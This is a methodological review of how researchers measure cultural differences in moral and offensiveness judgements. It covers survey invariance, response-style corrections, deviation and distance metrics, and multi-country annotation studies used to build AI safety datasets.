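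Configural invariance means that the same statements group together in every country. It lets researchers say that the trait has the same general structure everywhere, but not compare scores. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as whether loyalty rises faster with age in one country than in another. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need to compare averages. Suppose two equally loyal people in different countries both have a trait level of 2. If the loading is 1 in both countries but the intercept is 1.0 in one and 1.5 in the other, their expected answers are 3.0 and 3.5.

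These tests can detect a statement that is out of line with the others, but not a habit that raises every answer by the same amount, because that shows up in the model as a higher level of the trait. Researchers who delete the statements that fail may also remove the topics on which the cultures differ.

### The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire

According to moral foundations theory, people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, which cultures develop in different ways. The first questionnaire based on the theory measured care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It failed all three levels of invariance in a comparison of Iran with the United States. A study of 27 countries found that scores on its short form could not be validly compared between them.

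Atari and colleagues built a replacement with people from several cultures involved from the start. They split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution) and wrote 116 candidate statements. Because survey researchers had warned of problems with agree–disagree scales, respondents rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. The team cut the list to 90 statements after a trial in the United States and India, to 71 after a trial that added Iran, and to 50 after one in the United States, Ecuador and China. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and dropped 14 more statements that were tied to several foundations at once, leaving 36, six for each foundation.

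A company translated the questionnaire for the final survey, and independent bilingual researchers checked the translations. The choice of language still limited whom the samples could represent. The Belgian and Swiss participants answered in French, and the paper lists Spanish as the language for Morocco.

The six foundations appeared in all 19 countries, though one measure of fit was 0.896, just short of the conventional minimum of 0.90. Intercepts are unlikely to be exactly equal across so many groups, so the team used a method called alignment, which lets loadings and intercepts vary and looks for the solution in which most are nearly equal and only a few differ greatly. By convention, researchers may compare averages if no more than 25 per cent of these values are out of line. Hardly any loadings were out of line. The figures for intercepts were 5.3 per cent for care, 11.4 for proportionality,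 16.7 for authority, 21.9 for equality, 24.6 for loyalty and 39.5 for purity. Loyalty was only just within the limit, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six statements in each of 19 countries) were out of line and 29 would have been too many.

Atari and colleagues therefore consider averages comparable for every foundation except purity, for which they advise caution. The purity statement that performed worst compares the human body to a temple. They also warn against combining foundations into an "individualising" group (care and fairness) and a "binding" group (loyalty, authority and purity), as earlier researchers had done. That grouping was based mostly on data from North American and English-speaking participants, and a similar one appeared in only two of the 19 countries, Ireland and New Zealand.

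The paper's largest cultural difference is in purity. Purity scores had a correlation of 0.43 with a country's cultural distance from the United States, while no other foundation's correlation was above 0.25. The direction of this result is probably right. Purity averaged 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, and if Egyptian scores on one of the six statements were a full point too high, that would explain only 0.17 of the 1.68-point gap. The exact size of the gap is less reliable.

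### Centring each person's answers

A general habit of giving high ratings could still raise scores on all six foundations, because a higher rating on any of the 36 statements means more moral concern. Countries more distant from the United States did score higher on all six, although the result for equality was not statistically significant. This pattern would appear if people in those countries had such a habit, or if they took morality more seriously.

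Centring removes the habit of rating everything high or low by subtracting each person's own average from each answer, which leaves only their priorities. Egypt and Japan are a good test because, of the 19 countries, Egypt had the highest average on five of the foundations and Japan had the lowest on five. Every foundation has six statements, so the effect of centring can be calculated from the national averages that Atari and colleagues report.

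| Foundation | Egypt | Japan | Gap | Gap after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 | 3.03 | 1.35 | −0.10 |
| Equality | 3.56 | 2.27 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| Proportionality | 4.37 | 3.14 | 1.23 | −0.22 |
| Loyalty | 4.42 | 2.66 | 1.76 | +0.31 |
| Authority | 4.18 | 2.67 | 1.51 | +0.06 |
| Purity | 4.19 | 2.63 | 1.56 | +0.11 |

Before centring, Egyptians appear to care much more than the Japanese about every moral foundation. Afterwards the gaps are small, and the Japanese give slightly more priority to care, equality and proportionality. Centring has corrected a serious error if the 1.45-point difference in overall level was a response style, but it has removed the main finding if Egyptians really do feel more strongly about morality in general. The second explanation is plausible because 94 per cent of the Egyptian sample were Muslim and 47 per cent of the Japanese sample had no religion,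 and across the whole study Muslims scored higher than non-religious people on every foundation. Centred scores cannot show which explanation is right, because each person's scores must average zero and so nobody can score higher than others on every foundation.

Centring also doesn't correct for a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale. Researchers can adjust for this by dividing each person's centred answers by a measure of their spread. But this can also remove real differences, since some people use the ends of the scale because they have stronger convictions.

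### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers use anchoring vignettes to find out how each person uses the rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people, who are the same in every country. Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well they fulfil their duties to their parents. It also asks them to rate Ana, who phones her mother once a month, and Ben, who visits his mother every week and pays some of her bills.

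A respondent in one country rates herself 4, Ana 3 and Ben 5. A respondent in another country rates herself 3, Ana 1 and Ben 2. The first respondent gives herself the higher rating, but she places herself between Ana and Ben, while the second places herself above both. Researchers can recode the self-ratings as 1 for below Ana, 2 for level with Ana, 3 for between the two, 4 for level with Ben and 5 for above Ben. The first respondent then scores 3 and the second scores 5, which reverses their order.

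The method assumes that people apply the scale to themselves as they apply it to the characters, and that people everywhere see the characters in the same way. These assumptions may be reasonable when measuring how much people do for their parents, but they are much less reasonable for questions of value. The second respondent may have given Ana a 1 because she believes that a monthly phone call is not enough. The recoding removes that moral judgement by treating it as a difference in how she uses the scale.

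Researchers would need an act that all cultures consider wrong to the same degree to anchor a question about how wrong another act is. In the ten-society study of theft, violence and poisoning, people disagreed about how bad it was to poison a water supply by mistake, so such acts may be hard to find.

### Shared valuations and different starting points

Some differences might arise when people decide, after they have understood the question and weighed the options. Cohen and colleagues argue that people in different cultures value the individuals in a moral dilemma in much the same way but differ in how readily they intervene.

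The model starts from earlier research in which American students rated the worth of various kinds of people, including a nun, an astronaut and a terrorist, relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The ratings for each kind of person form a distribution. The more the distributions for two kinds of people overlap, the harder the model predicts it will be to choose between those people.

In the dilemmas, participants can save one person or group from death by intervening, but another will then die instead. The model treats the decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which tends to drift towards the choice that saves the higher-valued side. The participant decides when the total reaches one of two thresholds, "intervene" or "do nothing". Culture affects where the total starts. People who start closer to "do nothing" need less evidence to stand by than to intervene.

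In the first British experiment, with 32 participants in the analysis, the model fitted best when its starting point was shifted 10 per cent of the way towards "do nothing". In the second, with 58 participants and groups of different sizes, it fitted equally well without a shift. For 39 Chinese students, the best-fitting shift was 57 per cent. With this shift, the American valuations accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the Chinese students' choices and response times, compared with 32 per cent without it.

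Despite this striking fit, the experiment can't show that Chinese valuations match American ones, because nobody measured the Chinese valuations. The 93 per cent refers to averages over the participants, and the researchers fitted the starting point and four other parameters to the Chinese answers. The British students worked in a laboratory and the Chinese students on their own computers, which might explain part of the shift. Cohen and colleagues expect small differences in valuation between cultures and say that only large ones, such as a culture valuing rapists over police officers, would refute their evolutionary claim. Few people who believe that values differ between cultures claim differences that extreme.

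The most direct test would be to collect valuations in both countries and see whether Chinese choices follow the Chinese valuations more closely. Another is to swap which person dies if the participant does nothing. Suppose people in one country save a nun rather than a soldier 40 per cent of the time when they must intervene to save her, and 80 per cent when she survives if they do nothing. The difference between the two figures reflects their reluctance to intervene, and the average of 60 per cent roughly reflects how they value the nun relative to the soldier. If the average in another country is 45 per cent, a different starting point probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the countries. Response times can also help, because a starting point closer to "do nothing" should make decisions to stand by faster and decisions to intervene slower. Cohen and colleagues also suggest changing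 the consequences of a mistaken intervention, which should move the starting point.

Existing evidence suggests that starting points, such as a reluctance to act, do not explain everything. Cohen and colleagues suspect that they explain the differences found in earlier studies. But a reluctance to act should largely cancel out in the Moral Machine, which randomised which outcome required swerving, so it can hardly explain why the Eastern and Southern clusters differed over sparing the young. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that personal force had a weaker effect on moral judgements in some cultures, including those with stricter social norms. A fixed reluctance to intervene would not produce this pattern, though a reluctance that depended on how the victim dies might.

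A confirmed difference in starting points could itself be a moral disagreement. In the model, a person starts closer to "do nothing" if she considers it worse to intervene wrongly than to stand by wrongly. Many moral philosophers hold a similar view, that killing is worse than letting die. An analyst who subtracted the Chinese students' reluctance to intervene as a bias would remove that view from the verdict.

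## Formulas for measuring how far a group deviates

The measured distance between two cultural groups depends on the formula, even if everyone understands the question and uses the scale in the same way. "Deviation rate" appears to have no standard definition. Saakyan and colleagues reviewed how researchers had analysed disagreement in eight safety datasets. Researchers had used measures of agreement between raters for three datasets, averages or majority votes for two, and regressions or simulations for others.

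The nearest equivalent is the "label difference rate" in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023). People from five English-speaking countries labelled 1,580 online posts as hate speech or not, and the researchers counted the posts on which two countries' majority labels differed. By this measure, cultures A and B in the imaginary panel differ by 100 per cent on the one act they judged, even though a quarter of A's judges agree with B's majority.

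### Three references for a deviation rate

A deviation rate, by contrast, is the share of a group's individual judgements that differ from a reference. In the panel, 20 of A's 80 judges and 18 of B's 20 call the act wrong, so each group's rate depends on which reference is used.

| Reference verdict | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled verdict ("acceptable") | 25% | 90% |
| Each group's own majority | 25% | 10% |
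| Target population, half A and half B ("wrong") | 75% | 10% |

The pooled verdict is the easiest reference to obtain, but it is calculated from the groups' own votes, and group A casts 80 of the 100. A large group tends to be close to the pooled verdict because of its size. The deviation gap of 65 percentage points therefore partly reflects whom the organisers recruited.

The rate at which a group's members differ from their own majority measures how united the group is. By this measure, group B is more united than group A. On a question with two options, the rate can never exceed 50 per cent. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's does not give a deviation gap here, because the two groups have different references.

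Organisers usually want to use the target population as the reference. To do so, they need to know what that population thinks, for example from a representative survey that asked the same question. In a population that is half A and half B, 57.5 per cent would call the act wrong. The gap is again 65 points, but now A deviates more.

None of these rates adjusts for how close the vote was. A group with a deviation rate of 50 per cent is typical if the reference verdict won by 51 votes to 49, but remarkable if it won by 95 to 5.

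### Differences between averages

For ratings, the simplest measure is the group's mean rating minus the reference mean. If "wrong" counts as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the means are 0.25 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.38 for the whole panel, so A deviates by −0.13 and B by +0.52. When a question has only two answers, the mean determines what share of the group gave each one, but on a longer scale, groups with different answers can have the same mean. For example, the mean on a 7-point scale is 4 if everyone gives 4, or if half give 1 and half give 7. Averaging across items can also hide deviations, since a group that is stricter than the reference on some items and more lenient on others may have an average deviation of zero.

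Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Kogut and Singh's 1988 index, which researchers often use to compare countries, squares the difference between two countries' scores on each of several cultural dimensions, such as individualism. It then divides each square by that dimension's variance across countries and averages the results. Lee and colleagues compared this index with their hate speech labels. Labels from Singapore and South Africa, with a distance of 2.18, matched on 74.0 per cent of posts, the lowest figure for any pair. Labels from Australia and the United Kingdom, with a distance of 0.14, matched on 83.7 per cent, the highest. Over all ten pairs, the correlation between distance and agreement was −0.66. This suggests that culturally distant countries agree less, but the ten pairs come from only five countries, and Singapore's labels tended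 to differ most from the others, so Singapore alone may account for much of the correlation.

The index still compares only averages. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, point out that Brazil and Turkey have almost identical individualism scores, 38 and 37, and look similar on most other dimensions. But beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks, which a comparison of averages cannot detect.

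### Distances between whole sets of answers

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the share of each group that chose each answer. If p and q are the two groups' shares and m is the average of p and q, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where KL(p, m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when m matches p and grows as m becomes a worse description of p. In the panel, 25 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B answer "wrong", so m is 57.5 per cent "wrong" and 42.5 per cent "acceptable". The two KL terms are 0.31 and 0.37, which average to a divergence of 0.34 bits. This average would be 0 if the groups answered identically and 1 if they had no answer in common.

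The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, and for the panel the distance is 0.59. The two are easy to confuse because papers abbreviate both to "JSD". *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation for the divergence, while *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) use it for the distance. The values also depend on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the divergence for the same panel would be 0.24.

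Neither version accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in one country rates a joke 1 out of 5 for offensiveness, while everyone in a second country rates it 2 and everyone in a third rates it 5. The first country's divergence from each of the others is 1, the maximum, although it nearly agrees with the second. The earth mover's distance corrects this by counting how many steps along the scale people would have to move for two countries' answers to match, which is one step per person between the first and second countries and four between the first and third. *Demographic Pluralism* reports it as a check because some of its survey questions have ordered answers.

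A target population can also serve as the reference for these distances. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compares a language model's answers with those of survey respondents in each country, and uses 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as a similarity score. The score doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a model that is too strict can get the same score as one that is too lenient.

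### The cultural fixation index

Population geneticists use the fixation index to measure how separate two populations are. Muthukrishna and colleagues apply it to survey answers:

fixation index = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

H_T is the probability that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers. H_G is the same probability for two people from the same group, averaged over the groups. The index is 0 if the groups answer alike and 1 if each group is unanimous and the two groups disagree.

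In the panel, two judges from A differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and two from B with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. If the two cultures have equal weight, H_G is 0.278 and H_T is 2 × 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.489, so the index is 0.43. If each culture is weighted by headcount, H_G is 0.336 and H_T is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.471, so the index falls to 0.29, which matches culture's 29 per cent share of the variance in the panel. Equal weights are better for describing how far apart the two cultures are, and headcounts for describing how divided this panel is. A published value is hard to interpret without knowing which weights the researchers used.

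As printed, the paper's formula for questions with a fixed set of answers divides the variation between groups by the number of groups minus one. For two equally large groups, this doubles the result, so two completely opposed populations would score 2, although the paper gives the maximum as 1. Anyone calculating the index should first test it on such a case.

Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected by the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2014. They calculated the index for each question and averaged the results across questions about values, beliefs and behaviour.

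| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, but their distance from each other is 0.261, larger than any distance in the table. Two countries with the same distance from a reference may therefore have little in common. The average distance between regions was 0.11 within India, compared with 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. Treating India as a single cultural group therefore hides differences about as large as the one between the United States and Japan.

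All the distances from the United States and China are below 0.3, but that is not necessarily small. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* found cultural values of the index an order of magnitude higher than relevant genetic ones. Many small differences can also add up. In *Machine Learning Culture*, classifiers trained to tell whether a person came from the United States or from one other country were right 95.5 per cent of the time on average. The study used this accuracy as an alternative measure of distance, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the fixation index for the United States and 0.63 for China. The two measures disagree about particular countries. India is among the countries most distant from the United States by classifier accuracy, but it is closer than Japan by the fixation index. Sweden is among the closest to China by classifier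 accuracy, but it is further away than most countries by the fixation index.

The index is fairly robust to the choice of questions. When Muthukrishna and colleagues randomly dropped half of them, distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with the originals, and distances from China at 0.87. A more serious weakness is that the index misses differences in how strongly people hold a view, because the team merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" to reduce the effect of response styles. An average over questions about family, religion and politics may also be a poor guide to disagreement about one kind of judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive.

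A country's index may not describe the people who took part in a study. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in 36 countries. The project's researchers assigned each participant the culture of the country where the experiment took place. But the sites were universities and an online work platform, whose users tend to be richer and better educated than their compatriots, and some participants may have been migrants. Researchers who assign national cultural distances to crowd raters face the same problem.

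### Agreement within and between groups

The measures so far compare groups' answers in total. Another approach is to compare pairs of raters, and ask whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, define the Group Association Index as

Group Association Index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

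A value of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The index works with several measures of agreement, such as the share of pairs who give the same answer. By that measure, two judges from B agree 81 per cent of the time, while a judge from B and one from A agree 30 per cent of the time, so B's index is 81 divided by 30, or 2.7. A's is 2.1.

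For their main results, Prabhakaran and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. This corrects for chance agreement, which is common when nearly all items are harmless. They used a similar coefficient for pairs of raters from different groups. They then randomly shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a more extreme result than the real ones.

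D3, one of the two datasets, contains judgements by 4,309 raters from eight regions on whether social media posts were offensive. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. It was only 1.00 for the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), although agreement between that region's raters and everyone else was 0.087, the lowest for any region. The index was low because raters within the Sinosphere agreed with one another just as little. A group can therefore deviate a good deal from others without having a high index.

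High values can mislead as well. The highest in D3 was 2.23, for people over 50 in the Sinosphere. Their agreement with one another, 0.137, was hardly above Western Europe's 0.135, and their index was high mainly because their agreement with outsiders was only 0.061. The next highest, 2.17, was for just 41 people, who identified as neither men nor women. In the other dataset, where Americans rated the safety of chatbot conversations, the highest index for any combination of race and gender was 1.26, for white men. There were only nine, and they agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The index does not show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others, so researchers need to report average ratings alongside it.

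How far a group appears to deviate depends partly on how researchers define the groups. *D3CODE* (2024) compares raters grouped by region and by similarity in moral values, and the second grouping can put people from different continents together. Saakyan and colleagues prefer multilevel models to measures of agreement, because agreement measures need many raters in every combination of culture, age and gender.

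### Chance differences and small groups

Groups with identical views will usually appear to differ in a sample. Suppose 20 countries each supply five raters, and in every country exactly half the population considers a text offensive. Although the populations don't differ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates in the sample is about 78 percentage points, because with 20 such small groups, some are likely to be nearly unanimous in each direction.

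Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this problem for AI models whose accuracy varies between groups. They showed that common summaries, including the difference between the highest and lowest group and the average deviation from the mean, overestimate the true differences. For the variance between groups, the expected size of the error is simple:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

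Researchers can therefore estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. For a group of n raters with a rate y, Lum and colleagues estimate it as y(1 − y)/n. In the panel, subtracting it only reduces the variance between A and B from 0.211 to 0.208. The correction matters a lot with three raters per group, but the estimate is then a third too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would fix this.

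Margins of error need a separate correction because a common way of calculating them, resampling the data repeatedly, adds the sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates and calculated 95 per cent intervals from the corrected formula. In 1,000 runs, none of the intervals contained the true variance of zero. When they subtracted roughly twice as much for sampling noise, more than 99 per cent of the intervals contained it.

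Three raters are too few for a raw rate to be reliable. The rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. If 60 per cent of a group considers a text unsafe, the majority of three random members will call it safe 35 per cent of the time. Saakyan and colleagues accept groups of three, a common minimum, but they don't use the raw rate. They first treat every possible rate in the group as equally likely, then update on the votes. If two of three raters say "unsafe", the probability that most of the group would agree is 69 per cent. If 20 of 30 say so, the raw rate is the same but the probability is about 96 per cent. They base their score for an item's cultural sensitivity on these probabilities.

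Distances between distributions have the same weakness. If two groups are both split evenly on a question and three raters from each group answer it, the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.18 bits, about half the figure for cultures A and B. For comparison, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* used 100 answers per item to estimate a distribution.

Comparing the groups with random ones helps guard against mistaking chance differences for cultural ones. Lee and colleagues had five labels per post from each country. They repeatedly drew two random groups of five from all 25 labels, and the groups' majorities differed on about 19 per cent of posts. The average for pairs of countries was 21.2 per cent, so chance differences between five-person majorities could account for most of the label difference rate. The rate was 26 per cent for Singapore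 and South Africa, far outside the range for random groups, and about 16 per cent for Australia and the United Kingdom, below the chance level. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of culture, because the random groups mix countries and so include some cultural disagreement.

*Multi3Hate* (2024) ran the same check on hate speech that combines text and images. Random groups of annotators agreed on 79 per cent of items on average, while the groups from the United States and India agreed on about 68 per cent.

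### How much dissent remains

A correction can close a gap between groups by removing the people who disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods for detecting careless raters and found that they can instead remove people with minority opinions. Whether a correction keeps these people needs to be measured separately, and at least four measures could be used.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of all judges who gave answer i. For the panel, entropy is 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. If the organisers publish only the word "acceptable", it is 0. Entropy does not depend on who dissents, so dissent within A can hide the loss of dissent from B.

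A second candidate is the distance between the distributions of answers before and after the correction, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the change in each answer's share. It also ignores who gave which answer. Some of the original answers may come from people who clicked at random, and if so, a good correction should change the distribution.

The worst-off group's deviation rate is the highest rate at which any group deviates from the final verdict. For the panel, it is group B's 90 per cent. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on how dissent is distributed between groups, but small groups will often have the highest rate by chance.

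A final measure is the share of group majorities, over many items, that a reader could correctly work out from the output. Neither the word "acceptable" nor the statement "38 of 100 judges call the act wrong" shows what most judges in B answered, but a table of answers by group shows both majorities. The measure misses minorities within a group, such as the two judges in B who consider the act acceptable.

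These measures can conflict with a gap measure. Suppose the organisers exclude judges who disagree with the majority on too many questions. Judges from B often disagree with the majority, so the filter removes 17 of the 18 who call this act wrong. The judges from A who dissent on this act agree with the majority on most other questions, so they all stay. The panel now has 80 judges from A and three from B, one of whom calls the act wrong.

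| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation gap against the pooled verdict | 65 points | 8 points |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between A and B | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Fixation index, equal weights | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Entropy of all answers | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Share of all judges answering "wrong" | 38% | 25% |
| B's deviation rate, remaining judges | 90% | 33% |
| B's deviation rate, original judges | 90% | 90% |
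| B's apparent majority | "wrong" | "acceptable" |

The filter has changed nobody's mind and the verdict is the same as before, but by the first three measures the cultural difference has almost disappeared. Entropy falls only modestly, because A's 20 dissenters remain. The loss is clearest in B's apparent majority, which is now the opposite of its real one. The problem is visible in B's deviation rate only if the organisers calculate it from the original judges. If they use the remaining judges, the filter seems to have helped B.

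Chae and colleagues found a similar conflict in survey answers that language models generated for simulated people in different countries. They measured how far each country's answers diverged from the average of all countries, then divided the divergence in the simulated answers by the divergence in real ones. A ratio below 100 per cent means that the simulation understates the differences between countries. In a test on real survey data, they moved every country's answers a fifth of the way towards the average. This left only 62 per cent of the divergence between countries, but introduced an error into each country's answers equal to 0.5 per cent of the language models' typical error.

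The researchers compared three ways of prompting the models, using four models and two surveys. One method came closest to the real answers, by Jensen–Shannon divergence, in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. In all eight, it also understated the differences between countries the most, producing between 14 and 59 per cent of the real divergence between them. A method that gave the model only the person's country exaggerated the differences, producing 184 to 501 per cent of the real divergence.

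The ratio could serve as a fifth measure of retention for real crowds, with the answers before a correction as the baseline. But Chae and colleagues note that it measures only the size of the differences. If a correction swapped A's and B's answers, the ratio would still be 100 per cent, so it is safest to check each group's majority as well.

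## What happens when raters from many countries judge the same content

When people in different countries rate the same online comments, the national averages differ, but people within each country differ from one another much more. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) were among the first to measure this, in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. They collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same social media comments from crowd workers in 50 countries. The differences between countries were highly significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce them, although with so many ratings even small differences can be significant. Ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

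Later studies have confirmed and quantified both findings. Identifying the specific comments that raters from different cultures judge differently has been harder, because most datasets have only a few raters per country for each item.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports the study behind the D3 dataset. Its 4,309 participants lived in 21 countries, which the researchers grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the comments were plainly harmless and served as a check, and the researchers removed anyone who failed it. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

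The 4,554 comments were not typical of what people write online. The researchers chose half of them because they were likely to cause disagreement, and another 40 per cent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Everything was in English, and raters had to report a high level of English, so those from Egypt and Brazil may not resemble most Egyptians and Brazilians.

Average offensiveness ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19, where 0 means "not offensive at all") and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but the largest gap, 0.39 points, was less than a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. Individual differences accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance, about eleven times as much as countries (2.9 per cent) and regions (0.7 per cent) together.

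Regional averages can also hide differences between countries. Oceania and the Sinosphere had similar averages, but China's was below 0.6, the lowest of any country. More than two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than anywhere else, so China's low average may reflect who took part. The differences between regions remained when the researchers left China out.

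Half the participants read a definition of "extremely offensive" language before they started. The statistic for differences between regions was about a fifth lower among them than among the rest (15.2 compared with 19.0), so different ideas of what "offensive" means may explain some of the disagreement. But the definition covered only the top of the scale, and people still had to decide for themselves what counts as slightly offensive.

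### Care and Purity

After rating the content, the participants completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Davani and colleagues used their answers to test whether moral values explain the regional differences. They applied mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect operates through another. They found small but statistically significant mediated effects for Care (avoiding harm to others), at 0.034 points, and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), at 0.007 points.

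Raters who tend to choose high numbers could produce a similar result, since they would score high on Care and also rate comments as more offensive. But this habit should raise scores on all six foundations, and only Care and Purity mediated the regional differences. The result for Purity is less certain than the one for Care, because national averages of Purity scores are hard to compare.

The researchers then split each person's score into their country's average and their own distance from it. People one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For a country whose average was one point higher, the estimated increase was 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries this estimate was very uncertain (95 per cent interval from about −0.04 to 0.58) and not statistically significant. Because the country estimate is larger and so uncertain, these coefficients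 do not show that ratings depend mainly on individuals' moral values and less on those of their countries, as Davani and colleagues conclude. The variance shares are better evidence for that conclusion, and they are one reason why some researchers group raters by moral values instead of by country.

The regional differences affect software already in use. Davani and colleagues compared each region's majority votes with scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of comments. Perspective's scores correlated most strongly with the votes of Latin American and Arab raters and least with those of raters from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest this is because many of the crowd workers who label such data live in the Global South. They assume, however, that most websites using Perspective's English version are North American.

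### What the countries disagree about

In CREHate, Lee and colleagues' dataset of English hate speech labels, the majority label was the same in all five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) for 56.2 per cent of the posts. One country disagreed with the other four on 25.5 per cent, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3 per cent. Much of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since random groups of raters disagreed nearly as often.

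The team took 980 of the posts from an existing dataset that mostly reflects North America, and collected the other 600 from Reddit and from comments on news channels' YouTube videos in the four other countries. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5 per cent of the older posts and 76.2 per cent of the new ones. A dataset of mostly American posts may therefore understate how much countries disagree about posts from elsewhere.

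To find out why raters from different countries disagreed, two of the researchers classified 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They attributed 44 per cent of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38 per cent to subjective reactions, such as a rater's own opinion on a divisive topic. The classification is rough because the two agreed only moderately before they discussed their answers.

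Some of the disagreement probably comes from missing knowledge. Most raters in each of four countries labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hateful, but most South African raters did not. Someone who does not know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York could easily miss that the joke is racist. Australia was the only country where most raters did not label a comment containing "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, as hateful. If these raters did not recognise the insult, their votes are weak evidence of what their culture considers hate speech.

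The team also recruited Americans through one platform, Singaporeans through another and everyone else through a third, which may partly explain why Singapore's labels stood out.

Countries agree more about some kinds of harm than others. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares ratings of 200 English items with ratings of the corresponding items in 37 other languages or regional varieties, each by three local raters. The median local rating matched the English one in 98 per cent of cases for self-harm, 86 per cent for violence and 46 per cent for toxicity. On average, the local raters gave lower toxicity ratings than the English raters. But an exact match was harder for toxicity, which had five levels rather than three, and agreement about self-harm is easy if few items mention it. Translation may also have made some items milder or harsher. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), agreement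 was below 70 per cent for four pairs of languages, including Arabic with German and French with Russian.

When people judge broad categories of harm instead of individual comments, the overall pattern can be similar across countries. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst.

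### Culture after age, gender and ethnicity

If one country's raters are mostly young men, a difference in age or gender may look like a difference in culture. Davani and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and socio-economic status, but only one at a time. Saakyan and colleagues adjusted for all the standard demographics together in eight datasets, including D3, CREHate and the survey by Jiang and colleagues, but not the ratings from 50 countries. The eight were the only suitable ones they found when they followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched the main machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences for "culture", "dataset" and "safety". None of the eight had raters balanced by both culture and demographics.

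They analysed each dataset with a multilevel model, which separates how harsh a rater is from how harmful an item is. The base model is

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is rater i's rating of item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how much harsher than average the rater is, v_j is how much more harmful than average the item is, and ε_ij is the remainder. The full model adds what is known about the rater:

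H_ij = β₀ + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

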